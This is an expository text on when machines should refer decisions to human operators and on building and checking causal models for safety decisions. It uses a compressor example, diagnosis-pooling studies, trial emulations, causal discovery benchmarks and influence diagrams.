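### When the operator has too many cases

An operator who is right on 85% of hard cases when she gets ten of them may do much worse with a hundred. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) propose a referral rule that accounts for this. Their machine examines a batch of cases, decides some and refers the rest to one operator. It needs only two numbers about her for each possible workload *w*: her true positive rate (sensitivity) and her false positive rate (1 minus specificity). Designers can measure both in a trial without modelling how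 she thinks.

For each case, the machine calculates a *referral index*:

*R*(*p*, *w*) = expected cost if the machine decides − expected cost if the operator decides at workload *w*,

where *p* is the machine's probability that the object is a threat. Suppose a false alarm costs 8 and a missed threat 12, and the operator has a true positive rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 4.6%. If *p* is 50%, the machine's better choice is to raise the alarm, at an average cost of 4. The operator's expected cost is 0.5 × 4.6% × 8 + 0.5 × 13% × 12, or about 0.96, so the index is about 3. If *p* is 2%, the machine can dismiss the object at a cost of 0.24, while the operator would cost 0.39, mostly in false alarms. The index is then negative, and the machine should keep the case.

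The total cost of a batch is what it would cost if the machine decided every case, minus the sum of the indices of the referred cases. For a fixed workload *w*, the machine therefore does best by referring the *w* cases with the highest indices. It repeats this calculation for every workload the operator might have and picks the workload with the largest total saving. Each extra case makes the operator a little worse at all the others, so the machine can't just refer every case with a positive index.

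Kaza and colleagues tested the policy on a simulated radar screen, where people used a decision tree to classify moving objects as hostile or not. The first experiment, with usable data from 18 participants, measured accuracy at 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects per two-minute round. In the second, 14 other people worked through 12 batches of 30 objects twice, once with the machine choosing objects by the referral index and once with a blind policy that always referred seven objects at random. Seven was the best fixed number for random referral. The index policy had the lower average cost, and the difference was very consistent across participants (a paired *t* statistic of 25.61, where about 2 would normally count as significant).

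Random referral is a weak baseline, though. In simulations, a policy that chose cases by the index but always referred the same number did almost as well as the full policy, so most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right cases rather than from adjusting the workload. The first experiment also excluded 10 of its 28 participants for finishing less than 55% of their tasks, and these may have been the people most affected by high workloads. In this model, the operator's error rates depend on her workload but not on how hard each case is for her, so a machine using it could still refer scans that are as hard for the 65% reader as for the machine.

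A person's accuracy can also change over a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The best rule stays the same, except that the person's chance of being right now depends on the time. If the 85% reader drops to 65% by noon, the machine should stop sending her hard scans once she falls below 70%. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes a particular fatigue curve, while Mou and colleagues' system estimates the person's current reliability from her recent results. Their system beat ordinary learning to defer in tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, all with simulated experts.

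Such a system learns whether the person was right only on the cases it sends her. If it stops sending her cases after she does badly for an hour, it gets no evidence of whether she has recovered. Occasionally sending her a case anyway would provide that evidence, at the risk of a few extra errors.

### Pooling judgements instead of splitting cases

Deferral uses one judgement per case. The alternative is to collect a judgement from both the person and the machine and combine them by a formula. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,133 written medical cases in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had already submitted to an online platform, and gave the same cases to five large language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

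Each physician and model supplied a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A diagnosis earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. Each score was multiplied by a weight based on how accurate that physician or model had been on other cases. If a doctor lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while a model with equal weight lists the clot and then heart failure, the clot ranks first with 1.5 points and pneumonia second with 1.

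A physician combined with a model did better than either alone. The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, and adding a single physician to them still helped, because physicians and models made different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. When a physician had missed it, the models included it in 31% to 51% of cases.

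People and models that make unrelated mistakes rarely choose the same wrong disorder out of tens of thousands, but the correct one collects points from several lists. If they shared their mistakes, the wrong disorder would collect the points instead. Models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong, so a second model adds less variety than a person does.

A yes-or-no alarm offers much less room for this, because there is only one wrong answer, so two judges who are both wrong always agree. When one operator and one machine disagree, a weighted vote always goes to whichever has the larger weight, which amounts to ignoring the other.

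The study also differs from ordinary decision support because the physicians never saw the models' answers, so they could not repeat the models' mistakes through automation bias. Zöller and colleagues think the gains they measured are probably an upper bound for real clinics, since the platform's editors choose instructive cases and may leave out very common ones. The gain from adding a physician was smallest for the best model, so it may be smaller still with the much stronger models now available.

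Pooling takes a physician's time on every case, while deferral takes it only on some. Zöller and colleagues mention a compromise called a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a physician and the AI each give a diagnosis and a second physician joins only if they disagree or the first physician is unsure. Asking for the operator's choice before showing the machine's also helps because what the operator intends to do may reveal something the sensors missed.

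### Limits on what a pair can achieve

*Complementarity* is another name for synergy, where the pair outperforms both the person and the machine. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved when it is impossible, using a model in which the person and the machine each have an average loss on each kind of case. The model assumes that the pair's loss on each kind depends only on those two averages and always lies between them. The pair can then outperform both overall only by relying more on the person for some kinds of case and more on the machine for others.

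It follows that complementarity is impossible if either party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. It is also impossible if both have the same loss on every kind, or if the pair always gives the person's judgement the same weight. Donahue and colleagues show how much depends on the weights with two equally common kinds of patient record, where the loss is the average error in grading a disease:

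| | Person's loss | Machine's loss | Weight on person | Pair's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-placed trust, first kind | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Well-placed trust, second kind | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Misplaced trust, first kind | 1.00 | 0.35 | 90% | 0.94 |
| Misplaced trust, second kind | 0.50 | 0.65 | 10% | 0.64 |

In both examples, the person averages 0.75 and the machine 0.50, where lower is better. With well-placed trust the pair averages 0.45, better than either alone. With misplaced trust it averages 0.79, worse than either. The pair can do better than both even when the person and the machine find the same cases difficult. In another example, both do worse on the same kind of record, but the pair still does better than either because the person's advantage on the easier kind is large enough.

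A pair with a lower average loss than either of its members must also do no better than the person alone on at least one kind of case. In the well-placed example, the loss on the second kind of record is 0.35 for the person alone and 0.46 for the pair. If the kinds correspond to groups of patients, one group is worse off even though the average improves.

Deferral always satisfies the assumption that the pair's loss lies between the operator's and the machine's, because one or the other decides each case. Pooling can violate it, because a group can be right when every member is wrong. For example, three judges might each rank a different wrong diagnosis first and the correct one second. If first place earns 1 point and second place earns half a point, the correct diagnosis gets 1.5 points and each wrong one gets 1.

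In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability. They call a fixed formula for turning those probabilities into an answer *reliable* if it never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the cases are like. They prove that a reliable formula must always follow the same party, except when another is completely certain.

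An invented set of 100 patients shows how a sensible formula can fail:

| Machine's probability of disease | Doctor's probability of disease | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 60 | 60 |
| 80% | 40% | 15 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 15 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 10 | 10 |

The doctor and the machine are both calibrated. Of the 75 patients to whom the machine gives 80%, 60 have the disease, and of the 25 to whom it gives 40%, 10 do. The same figures hold for the doctor. If either decides alone, answering "yes" above 50%, 75 of the 100 answers are right. If the hospital instead follows whichever is more confident, meaning further from 50%, it answers "yes" for all 30 patients on whom they disagree. None of these 30 has the disease, so the hospital gets only 60 right. Averaging the two probabilities also gets 60 right.

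The formula fails because an 80% that is correct on average is wrong in the cases where the other party gives 40%. Calibration shows how far the hospital can trust each party alone, but not how far it can trust one when the other disagrees. A hospital that had recorded both parties' probabilities with the outcomes would see the pattern and could get all 100 right.

The theorem shows that every such formula fails on some set of cases, not that it fails on most, and a real set of patients is unlikely to be this contrived. It also does not apply when the parties' judgements are known to be independent, or when someone has learned from records how those judgements relate. Learning to defer relies on such records, so the theorem is a reason to collect them rather than to reject deferral.

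Without such records, Peng and colleagues suggest putting one party in charge and letting the other overrule it only when it is obviously wrong. For example, an operator who can see that the compressor has stopped can safely overrule a model that reports it running normally. Being 95% sure is not enough, because that confidence may be wrong in exactly the cases where operator and model disagree.

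## How causal models are built and when they can be trusted

The estimate that cutting the load lowers a shaking compressor's risk from 30% to 2% depends on the assumption that the machines operators left alone were otherwise like the rest, which no one can check from the records. Building a causal model means writing such assumptions down, so that people can work out what follows from them and argue about whether they are true.

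### Variables, arrows, mechanisms and noise

The usual form is a *structural causal model*. It consists of variables, arrows from each variable to those it directly influences, a mechanism that sets each variable's value, and noise. D’Souza and Cheng (2026), in *Causal Machine Learning for Risk Informed Decision Making in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, write the mechanism for a variable *X*ᵢ as

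*X*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*PA*ᵢ, *U*ᵢ).

*PA*ᵢ stands for the variable's parents, the ones with arrows pointing into it. *U*ᵢ is the noise, meaning every other influence that the model leaves unexplained. For the compressor, let *W* be bearing wear, *V* vibration, *A* the load cut (1 if the operator cuts the load, 0 if not) and *Y* failure. One plausible model is:

- *W* = *U*_W
- *V* = *f*_V(*W*, *U*_V)
- *A* = *f*_A(*V*, *U*_A)
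- *Y* = *f*_Y(*W*, *A*, *U*_Y)

Wear makes the machine shake and also makes it fail. The operator sees the shaking and sets the load, which affects whether the machine fails. Nobody measures wear directly. The noise term *U*_A represents everything else that influences the operator's decision, such as an alarm going off at the same time.

The intervention do(*A* = 0) replaces the third equation with *A* = 0 and leaves the other three unchanged. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) explains that this removes every arrow into *A* in the diagram. This is why observing a machine's load and setting it lead to different conclusions about its bearing. If we find a machine running at full load, it was probably not shaking much, so its bearing is probably sound. If the manager orders full load for every machine, we learn nothing about any bearing from the order.

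A counterfactual uses the same equations but keeps the noise terms of one case. To ask whether a load cut would have saved last night's compressor, an investigator infers what she can about the noise terms from what happened, sets *A* to 1 and recalculates *Y*.

### Calculating an effect from records

When the right variables are on record, the *adjustment formula* gives the result of an action that nobody has tried as a policy:

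*P*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_z *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *P*(*z*).

The calculation first finds the outcome rate in each group *z* among cases that received action *x*. It then averages these rates, weighting each group by its share of all cases.

In the compressor's records, *z* is vibration, and the machine was shaking in half of the 2,000 episodes. If nobody ever cut the load, the failure rate would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 6% = 18%. The raw failure rate in episodes left at full load is much lower, 90 out of 1,100 or 8.2%, because the machine was shaking in only 100 of those episodes.

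The formula holds if *Z* meets what Pearl calls the *back-door criterion*. *Z* must contain nothing that the action influences, and it must block every path between action and outcome that starts with an arrow into the action. In the model above there is one such path, from the load cut back to vibration, back to wear, and forward to failure. Holding vibration fixed blocks it, so vibration is enough even though nobody measured wear. But if operators also listen for grinding, a second path runs through the noise they hear, and adjusting for vibration no longer suffices. (A path on which two arrows meet head to head at a variable is already blocked, and adjusting for that variable can open it.)

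The records must also contain each action in each group. Operators never cut the load at low vibration, so the formula cannot give the failure rate the plant would have if they always cut it.

Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. Suppose an engineer also adjusts for vibration an hour after the decision. The load cut affects that vibration, so vibration is a *mediator*, a variable through which the action has some of its effect. If she compares only machines with equal vibration an hour later, her estimate will leave out any benefit that came from reducing vibration.

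Adjusting for a common cause can change a risk estimate substantially. In D'Souza and Cheng's simulated plant, harsh operating conditions cause both pump failure and failure of the whole system. The system failed in 42% of the cases in which the pump had failed. After adjustment for operating conditions, the estimated risk of system failure when the pump is forced to fail was 21%, and the difference in risk between a failed pump and a working one fell from 37 percentage points to 15.

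*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the correlation and the causal effect have opposite signs. A car's camera misses fewer objects when they are bright, but only because the weather affects both brightness and visibility. Brightness itself makes detection worse. Brightening the images, based on the correlation, would raise the share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%, while aiming for medium brightness, based on the causal analysis, would lower it to 5.39%. In both examples the researchers wrote the model themselves, so they could not have overlooked a confounder.

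### What the records leave open

If operators cut the load for reasons nobody recorded, we can still find the highest and lowest possible risks by assuming the worst, and then the best, for every missing outcome.

Operators cut the load in 900 of the 1,000 high-vibration episodes and left the other 100 alone. Of those 100, 30 ended in failure. Nobody saw what would have happened in the other 900 without a load cut. If none of them would have failed, the risk of failure without a load cut across all 1,000 episodes is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. If all of them would have failed, it is 930 in 1,000, or 93%.

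Of the 900 episodes with a load cut, 18 failed. How many of the other 100 would have failed with a cut is unknown, so the risk with a cut is between 18 and 118 in 1,000, or 1.8% and 11.8%. The benefit of cutting the load could be as high as 93 − 1.8 = 91.2 points or as low as 3 − 11.8 = −8.8 points, in which case load cuts cause failures. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range, which is always 100 points wide because the records contain only one of the two possible outcomes for each episode.

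Assumptions do narrow it:

| Assumption | Risk without a cut | Risk with a cut | Benefit, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% to 93% | 1.8% to 11.8% | −8.8 to 91.2 |
| A load cut never causes a failure | 4.8% to 93% | 1.8% to 4.8% | 0 to 91.2 |
| Operators cut the load in the worse cases | 30% to 93% | 1.8% to 2% | 28 to 91.2 |
| The two groups were alike | 30% | 2% | 28 |

A mechanical engineer might be willing to vouch for the assumption in the second row. Under it, the 18 machines that failed despite a cut would have failed anyway, which raises the lower limit on failures without a cut to 18 + 30 = 48 in 1,000. Likewise, the 70 machines that survived at full load would also have survived a cut, so at most 48 in 1,000 fail with one. Cutting the load therefore does not raise the overall failure rate, but this doesn't settle whether to cut it, since a cut is worth its cost only if it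 lowers the rate by more than 5 percentage points.

The third row does settle the decision, even though the plant doesn't know the exact benefit. If operators cut the load in the worse cases, those 900 machines would have failed at least 30% of the time without the cut, because the other 100 failed at that rate. With the cut, the 100 would have failed at most 2% of the time, which is the rate among the 900. Cutting the load therefore lowers the failure rate by at least 28 percentage points.

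But the assumption could be backwards. Perhaps operators left machines at full load mainly on freezing nights when the crew was short, and the cold also made failures more likely. The 100 would then be the worse cases, and the benefit would be at most 28 points and possibly negative. The table of counts would be the same either way, so someone has to ask the operators or run an experiment to find out.

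### Where the arrows come from

Engineers have drawn causal diagrams under other names for decades. One example is the fault tree, which traces a system failure back to the combinations of component faults that could produce it. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* (Cox, 2021) places fault trees near the simple end of a range of causal models that extends to full simulators. Gansch and colleagues point out that a fault tree normally treats its basic events as independent, which rules out confounders. In their model of a car's sensors, dense traffic affects detection and also hides objects from view. When they allowed for that link, a standard importance score for hidden objects rose about 30%, but the higher score mixes the effect of hidden objects with that of traffic.

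Gansch and colleagues propose that experts draw the arrows in the causal graph and that the probabilities come from data, because experts are better at explaining how a fault spreads than at estimating how often it does. D'Souza and Cheng also want experts to check that each link makes physical sense. But experts can leave out a cause they have never noticed.

Experiments depend less on anyone's understanding. If a coin flip, rather than an operator, decides which machines get a load cut, no hidden reason can influence the choice. Leaving 100 shaking compressors at full load would cost about 3,000 in failures, compared with 700 if operators cut the load on all of them. But the largest gap in the records is at low vibration, and filling it would be cheap. Cutting the load on 100 quiet machines costs 500 and, if it works as well as it seems to at high vibration, saves about 560 in failures.

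*Causal discovery* algorithms try to infer the arrows in a causal diagram from data. Many test which variables stop being related once others are held fixed. Suppose load, temperature and wear are all correlated, but load and wear are unrelated among machines at the same temperature. The algorithm then removes the direct link between load and wear. The remaining links could mean that load heats the machine and heat wears the bearing, that wear produces heat and the heat makes someone change the load, or that heat affects both load and wear. All three leave the same pattern in the data, so the algorithm may return a set of possible diagrams instead of one.

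Language models can propose a diagram from the names of the variables, even with little or no data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, note that such proposals can rest on what the names mean as well as on statistics, so testing them is different from testing algorithms that use only numbers. A language model could easily propose that wear causes vibration, but it could not account for short-staffed nights at this plant unless someone supplied that information.

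### The case for adding physics

Physical law is the most dependable source of causal structure where it applies. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, argues in its position paper *AI + Safety* (2018) that dangerous systems need causal and physical models alongside data. Its reason is that engineers design these systems so that serious accidents almost never happen, which leaves a learned model with few to learn from.

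DNV's example is golf on the moon. A caddy who had data on the roughly 8,500 full shots of a professional tournament could recommend clubs very well, but only on Earth. The only data point from the moon is a shot the astronaut Alan Shepard hit in 1971. The equation for a ball's flight works in both places, once someone changes the values for gravity and air density. On Earth, a club with a steeply angled face puts backspin on the ball, which shortens the shot. The moon has almost no air, so spin has little effect there, and the club that launches the ball closest to 45 degrees sends it farthest. In DNV's simulation, the pitching wedge had the shortest range on Earth and the longest on the moon, so a caddy relying on the Earth data would have ranked it last.

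The equation does not describe how much golfers' swings vary, so DNV would still take that from data.

DNV also sees machine learning as a way to speed up physics simulations. A detailed simulation can take days, while a controller may need an answer in seconds. Engineers can run the simulator in advance on a limited number of cases and train a *surrogate*, a quick approximation, on the results. DNV prefers a kind called an *emulator*, which matches the simulator exactly on the cases already run and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions for the rest. Those estimates help engineers choose what to simulate next, and for safety DNV would concentrate new simulations on the boundary between harmless and dangerous conditions. Engineers can also build known constraints into the surrogate, for instance that stress on the bearing never falls as load rises.

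Sometimes the physics is simple enough to work out by hand. In 1997 a Swedish magazine found that the new Mercedes A-Class could overturn when it swerved at moderate speed. A car in a turn of radius *r* tips over when the turning force has more leverage than gravity. This happens at speeds above √(*grb*/*h*), where *g* is the strength of gravity, *b* is half the distance between the left and right wheels, and *h* is the height of the car's centre of mass. The car skids when its tyres lose their grip, at speeds above √(*μgr*), where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road. If *b*/*h* is smaller than *μ*, the car tips before it skids. An engineer can therefore predict the effect of lowering the car without using crash records.

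Mercedes's engineers surely knew this physics, but the car still overturned. DNV argues that designers need to search systematically through combinations of conditions. A simulator also covers only the causes that its builders include. In DNV's other example, SpaceX relied on simulations and earlier experience to plan the first Falcon Heavy flight in 2018. Two boosters landed safely, but the third missed its landing ship by 90 metres because it had too little ignition fluid to relight two of its engines.

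DNV limits its argument to problems where causal knowledge is available at least in principle. The compressor qualifies in part, because mechanics can predict how the force on a bearing changes with load, but someone has to measure how worn a particular bearing is. No comparable law predicts how a defendant will respond to supervised release, or whether a night-shift operator will notice an alarm. Patients fall in between, since physiology explains a good deal about what a drug does but much less about who will keep taking it. Emulators have a related weakness. Unless engineers also compare the simulator with the real machine, an emulator's uncertainty covers only what the simulator would have calculated, and the emulator will reproduce the simulator's mistakes while reporting little uncertainty.

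### Checking estimates against randomised trials

Where there is neither a law nor an experiment to rely on, analysts have to make statistical adjustments to whatever records exist. In medicine, researchers can test how well this works by estimating a drug's effect from ordinary records and comparing the estimate with the result of a randomised trial.

The RCT-DUPLICATE project used American insurance claims to imitate the patients, treatments and outcomes of 32 trials, as described in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023). The team matched treated and comparison patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered each plan before analysing the results. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 106 comparisons between trials and their emulations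 from 49 studies, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. A comparison counts as "close" if the records could reproduce the main features of the trial's design.

| | Comparisons | Correlation with trial results | Agreement on statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Close | 16 | 0.93 | 94% |
| Not close | 16 | 0.53 | 56% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 50% |
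| Close | 62 | 0.83 | 58% |

Adjustment worked for one of the trials, LEADER, and failed for another, IMPACT. The results are hazard ratios, where a figure below 1 means fewer bad outcomes on the drug. For LEADER, a diabetes trial, the raw records gave 0.57, which made the drug look far better than it was. Adjustment moved the figure to 0.82, close to the trial's 0.87. IMPACT, a trial in chronic lung disease, found 0.85, but the raw records gave 1.22. Adjustment lowered the figure only to 1.13, so a helpful treatment still looked harmful.

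Most of these analysts could have known the trial's result before they started. The RCT-DUPLICATE team could not in two cases, because the trial results had not yet been released. The team estimated 0.91 for one trial, where the result was 0.98, and 1.35 for the other, where it was 1.28. The second match is weak evidence, because that trial was too small to rule out any value between 0.59 and 2.79.

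In the 2026 review, the estimates from records were on average only 3% lower than those from the trials. This is partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, and only 59% of the estimates were within 20% of the trial's. Effects seem to be harder to estimate in cancer. *Target trial emulation in oncology* found that only 9 of 21 comparisons agreed with the trial on both the size of the effect and its statistical significance.

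Wang and Schneeweiss stress that chance and differences in design, as well as hidden confounders, contribute to disagreements between database studies and trials, and that these causes are hard to separate. A study using a database may include older patients than the trial did, or people who stop taking the drug sooner, and so address a slightly different question. Published results may also overstate how often the two agree. The RCT-DUPLICATE team chose trials that looked possible to imitate, and only 35% of the studies in the 2026 review had a publicly available protocol, so some failures may never have been published. A plant that records four or five variables for each compressor can adjust for far fewer than an insurer that records 100.

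### Discovery algorithms on systems with known structure

Testing a causal discovery algorithm requires a system whose true diagram is known, and few such systems exist. Researchers have long used a set of protein measurements called Sachs, but *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026) notes that several groups dispute its supposedly correct diagram.

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built two devices to solve this problem (*The Causal Chambers*, 2024). One is a tunnel with a coloured light source, rotating polarising filters and light sensors. The other is a small wind tunnel with two fans and several barometers. A computer sets the controls and records the readings. The researchers confirmed the causal links with randomised experiments.

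The algorithms did poorly on these simple machines. Two found the strong, roughly proportional effects of the lamp's colour settings on the light sensors, but had trouble with the nonlinear effects of the filters and the weak effects of some extra lights. One of the two returned 12 possible causal diagrams. PCMCI+, a widely used method for data recorded over time, did about as well as random guessing on the wind tunnel data, although it was designed for data of that kind.

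Experiments help algorithms find causal links. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) used 40,000 measurements from the light tunnel, most of them taken while researchers were overriding one of the colour settings. Without being told which setting had changed, the algorithm found all 23 true links and added 4 false ones. This was easier than finding the links in the full tunnel, though, because there were only ten variables and 21 of the true links ran from the colour settings to the sensors, a kind of link that the older methods also found.

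Rivers provide a test outside the laboratory, because maps show which measuring station is upstream of which. Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025), in *CausalRivers*, collected five years of water-flow readings from more than 1,000 stations in Germany. They compared discovery algorithms with a rule that needs almost no data, which is that the bigger river is downstream. The scores below are AUCs, so 0.5 is guessing:

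| | Any five connected stations | Five in a single chain | Five, with a shared cause hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger river is downstream | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Same rule, linking only to the next larger river | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| VAR, a simple linear method | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| PCMCI | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Using one piece of knowledge about rivers gave better results than some algorithms achieved with five years of readings, which supports DNV's argument. The algorithms' scores also overstate how well they would do in practice, because Stein and colleagues reported each method at its best settings, which nobody could pick without knowing the true map. A pretrained network improved a great deal after further training on Bavarian rivers, and then beat the best other method on half of the tests in eastern Germany. This is encouraging for a company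 that has many similar plants and the correct diagram for some of them.

Newer methods train on huge numbers of artificial systems before they are used on real data. *CDFM* (2026) reports that one such model had strong results on the light tunnel. Li and colleagues compared many old and new methods on 1,200 test systems and some real data. No method was best everywhere, and methods that did well on purely artificial systems did not reliably do well on the rest. A pretrained model may also score well because the test resembles its training data, so Li and colleagues are holding back half of their systems for later rounds.

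Even with only two variables, it is hard to tell which is the cause. *FoundCause* (2026) reports that three specialised methods chose the right direction only about 60% of the time on a standard collection of real pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Industrial plants may not need a full causal diagram, however. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (2026) sets the narrower task of finding what influences one chosen variable.

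An engineer who skips the diagram and relies on a forecasting model can misjudge the effect of changing an input. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) tested pretrained forecasting models on this task. On the wind tunnel, they predicted only 0.2 to 0.5 times the true effect of a change in fan load. Further training raised this to about 0.7, but it also made the models overestimate effects on the light tunnel, predicting 1.6 to 2.1 times the true size. If a forecaster predicted half the true benefit of a load cut, the decision at high vibration would stay the same, but the decision at low vibration would be reversed.

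### Missing causes, loops and changed mechanisms

A missing confounder causes errors even when the rest of the diagram is right. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) tested methods for tracing a fault in the light tunnel to its root cause. With every variable visible, the best method scored 100%. When the researchers hid the true root cause, so that the right answer became the variables it directly affects, that method's score fell by 50 points and another's fell by 21. A new method designed for hidden causes started at 88% and lost only 2 points. But it scored only 63% when there were several variables to find, so even a method that allows for missing causes can't be relied on to locate their effects.

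Feedback is hard to model because standard causal diagrams do not allow a variable to influence itself through a loop. The usual remedy is to give each moment its own variables, so that vibration now affects how much the load is reduced now, which affects vibration a minute later. This works only if the sensors take readings faster than the loop runs.

A controller can also hide a causal effect in the data. Gamella and colleagues' wind tunnel can adjust its fans continuously to keep the pressure constant. Suppose pressure equals fan power minus leakage, and the controller raises the power by exactly as much as the leakage grows. The recorded pressure then never changes, so it shows no relation to fan power, even though the fans maintain it. Many discovery algorithms assume that effects do not cancel out like this, and would miss the fans' effect on the pressure. That assumption is a poor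 fit for a plant full of automatic controllers, which are designed to produce such cancellation.

Mechanisms can also change after someone has measured them. Water travels faster when a river is full, so the delay between two stations varies through the year, but many algorithms assume a fixed delay.

Causal models do have an advantage when conditions change, as long as the change happens elsewhere in the diagram. Gamella and colleagues compared models that predicted a light sensor's reading. One used only the lamp's colour settings, which cause the reading, and another also used other variables. The second model was more accurate under the original conditions but did worse when the researchers altered the extra variables. The model that used only causes was the most stable overall. For the same reason, the compressor's 30% and 2% still hold if the operators' habits change. A new type of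 bearing would change how wear and load lead to failure, so the plant would have to measure both risks again.

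## Giving the operator a causal model

A risk score of 30% warns an operator that a shaking compressor may fail. It does not show whether the bearing or the sensor is at fault, how much a load cut would help, or what findings would make a load cut the wrong choice. A causal model can show her all of this if its builders add the available actions and their costs, which turns it into an *influence diagram*.

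### An influence diagram for the compressor

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues use influence diagrams to advise control room operators. In these diagrams, chance nodes stand for things the operator does not choose, decision nodes for her options, and utility nodes for how good or bad the result is. The arrows work as in other causal diagrams, except that an arrow into a decision node means the operator knows the value of the node it comes from when she chooses.

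Suppose the plant's engineers want to allow for loose sensors, which can make a healthy machine appear to shake. Their diagram has six nodes, with invented numbers that match the plant's records:

- Bearing (chance): worn in 25% of episodes.
- Sensor (chance): loose in a third of episodes, whatever the state of the bearing.
- Reading (chance): high if the bearing is worn or the sensor is loose, and otherwise low.
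- Load (decision): leave it or cut it, after seeing the reading.
- Failure (chance): 54% at full load and 3.6% after a cut if the bearing is worn; 6% and 0.4% if it is sound.
- Cost (utility): 5 for a load cut and 100 for a failure.

Now the vibration alarm goes off. Worn bearings account for 25% of all episodes and always give a high reading. Sound bearings account for the other 75% and give a high reading a third of the time, so high readings from sound bearings make up another 25% of all episodes. Half of all high readings therefore come from worn bearings, and the alarm raises the probability of wear from 25% to 50%.

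The software then compares the two actions. Abbas and colleagues write the expected utility of an action *a*ᵢ as

EU(*a*ᵢ) = Σⱼ *U*(*a*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ) *P*(*h*ⱼ | ε),

where the *h*ⱼ are the possible hidden states, here a worn or a sound bearing, and ε is the evidence so far. The best action is the one with the highest expected utility, or the lowest expected cost. Leaving the load alone costs an average of 54 if the bearing is worn and 6 if it is sound, so at even odds it costs 30. Cutting the load costs 8.6 or 5.4, which averages 7. The software recommends a cut.

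A learned model that predicted failure separately under each action could have produced the same recommendation. The diagram becomes more useful when the operator learns something the records do not contain. Suppose she checks the sensor and finds it loose. A loose sensor gives a high reading whatever the state of the bearing, so the reading is no longer evidence of wear, and the probability of wear falls back to 25%. If the sensor is firmly attached, only a worn bearing can explain the reading.

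| What she knows | Probability of wear | Cost of leaving the load | Cost of cutting it | Cost of cutting it on a freezing night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading is high | 50% | 30 | 7 | 22 |
| High, and sensor is loose | 25% | 18 | 6.2 | 21.2 |
| High, and sensor is firm | 100% | 54 | 8.6 | 23.6 |

On an ordinary night, cutting the load is best in every row, so she need not check the sensor. On a freezing night, when gas is scarce and a load cut costs 20, she should cut the load unless the sensor is loose. She can also use the diagram to work out whether to walk to the machine and check. The sensor is loose in two thirds of cases with a high reading, so if she checks first, the average cost is (2/3 × 18) + (1/3 × 23.6), or 19.9. Cutting without checking costs 22, so the check is worthwhile if it costs less than about 2.

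A *dynamic* influence diagram has a copy of these nodes for each moment, with links from one moment to the next.

### Tracing a fault to its cause

An influence diagram includes only the causes that its builders put in it. If a misaligned shaft is shaking the compressor and the diagram has no node for shafts, the software will assign a probability of 100% to a worn bearing as soon as the operator confirms that the sensor is firmly attached.

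Engineers also use software to search data for the causes of faults, which is called automated root-cause analysis. They need it in factories and in computer systems, where one slow database can delay every service that relies on it. The simplest method ranks the measurements by how far each has moved from normal. Suppose a cooling pump slows down, the oil heats up, and the hot oil makes the bearing shake. The coolant flow has moved by 3 standard deviations, the oil temperature by 5 and the vibration by 9. The simple method ranks vibration first, although it is only a symptom. A causal method looks for the change that the other changes do not explain. The coolant flow explains the oil temperature, which explains the vibration, so this method picks the coolant flow.

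If the bearing cracks and only the vibration changes, the simple method gets the right answer without a diagram. It can do better than a causal method whose diagram is wrong. If the engineers left out the arrow from oil temperature to vibration, the causal method would report two root causes for the pump fault, one of them false. A missing cause can lead to similar errors, as the light-tunnel experiments showed. A fair comparison would therefore include both faults that spread and faults that don't, and would give the causal method a diagram with realistic mistakes.

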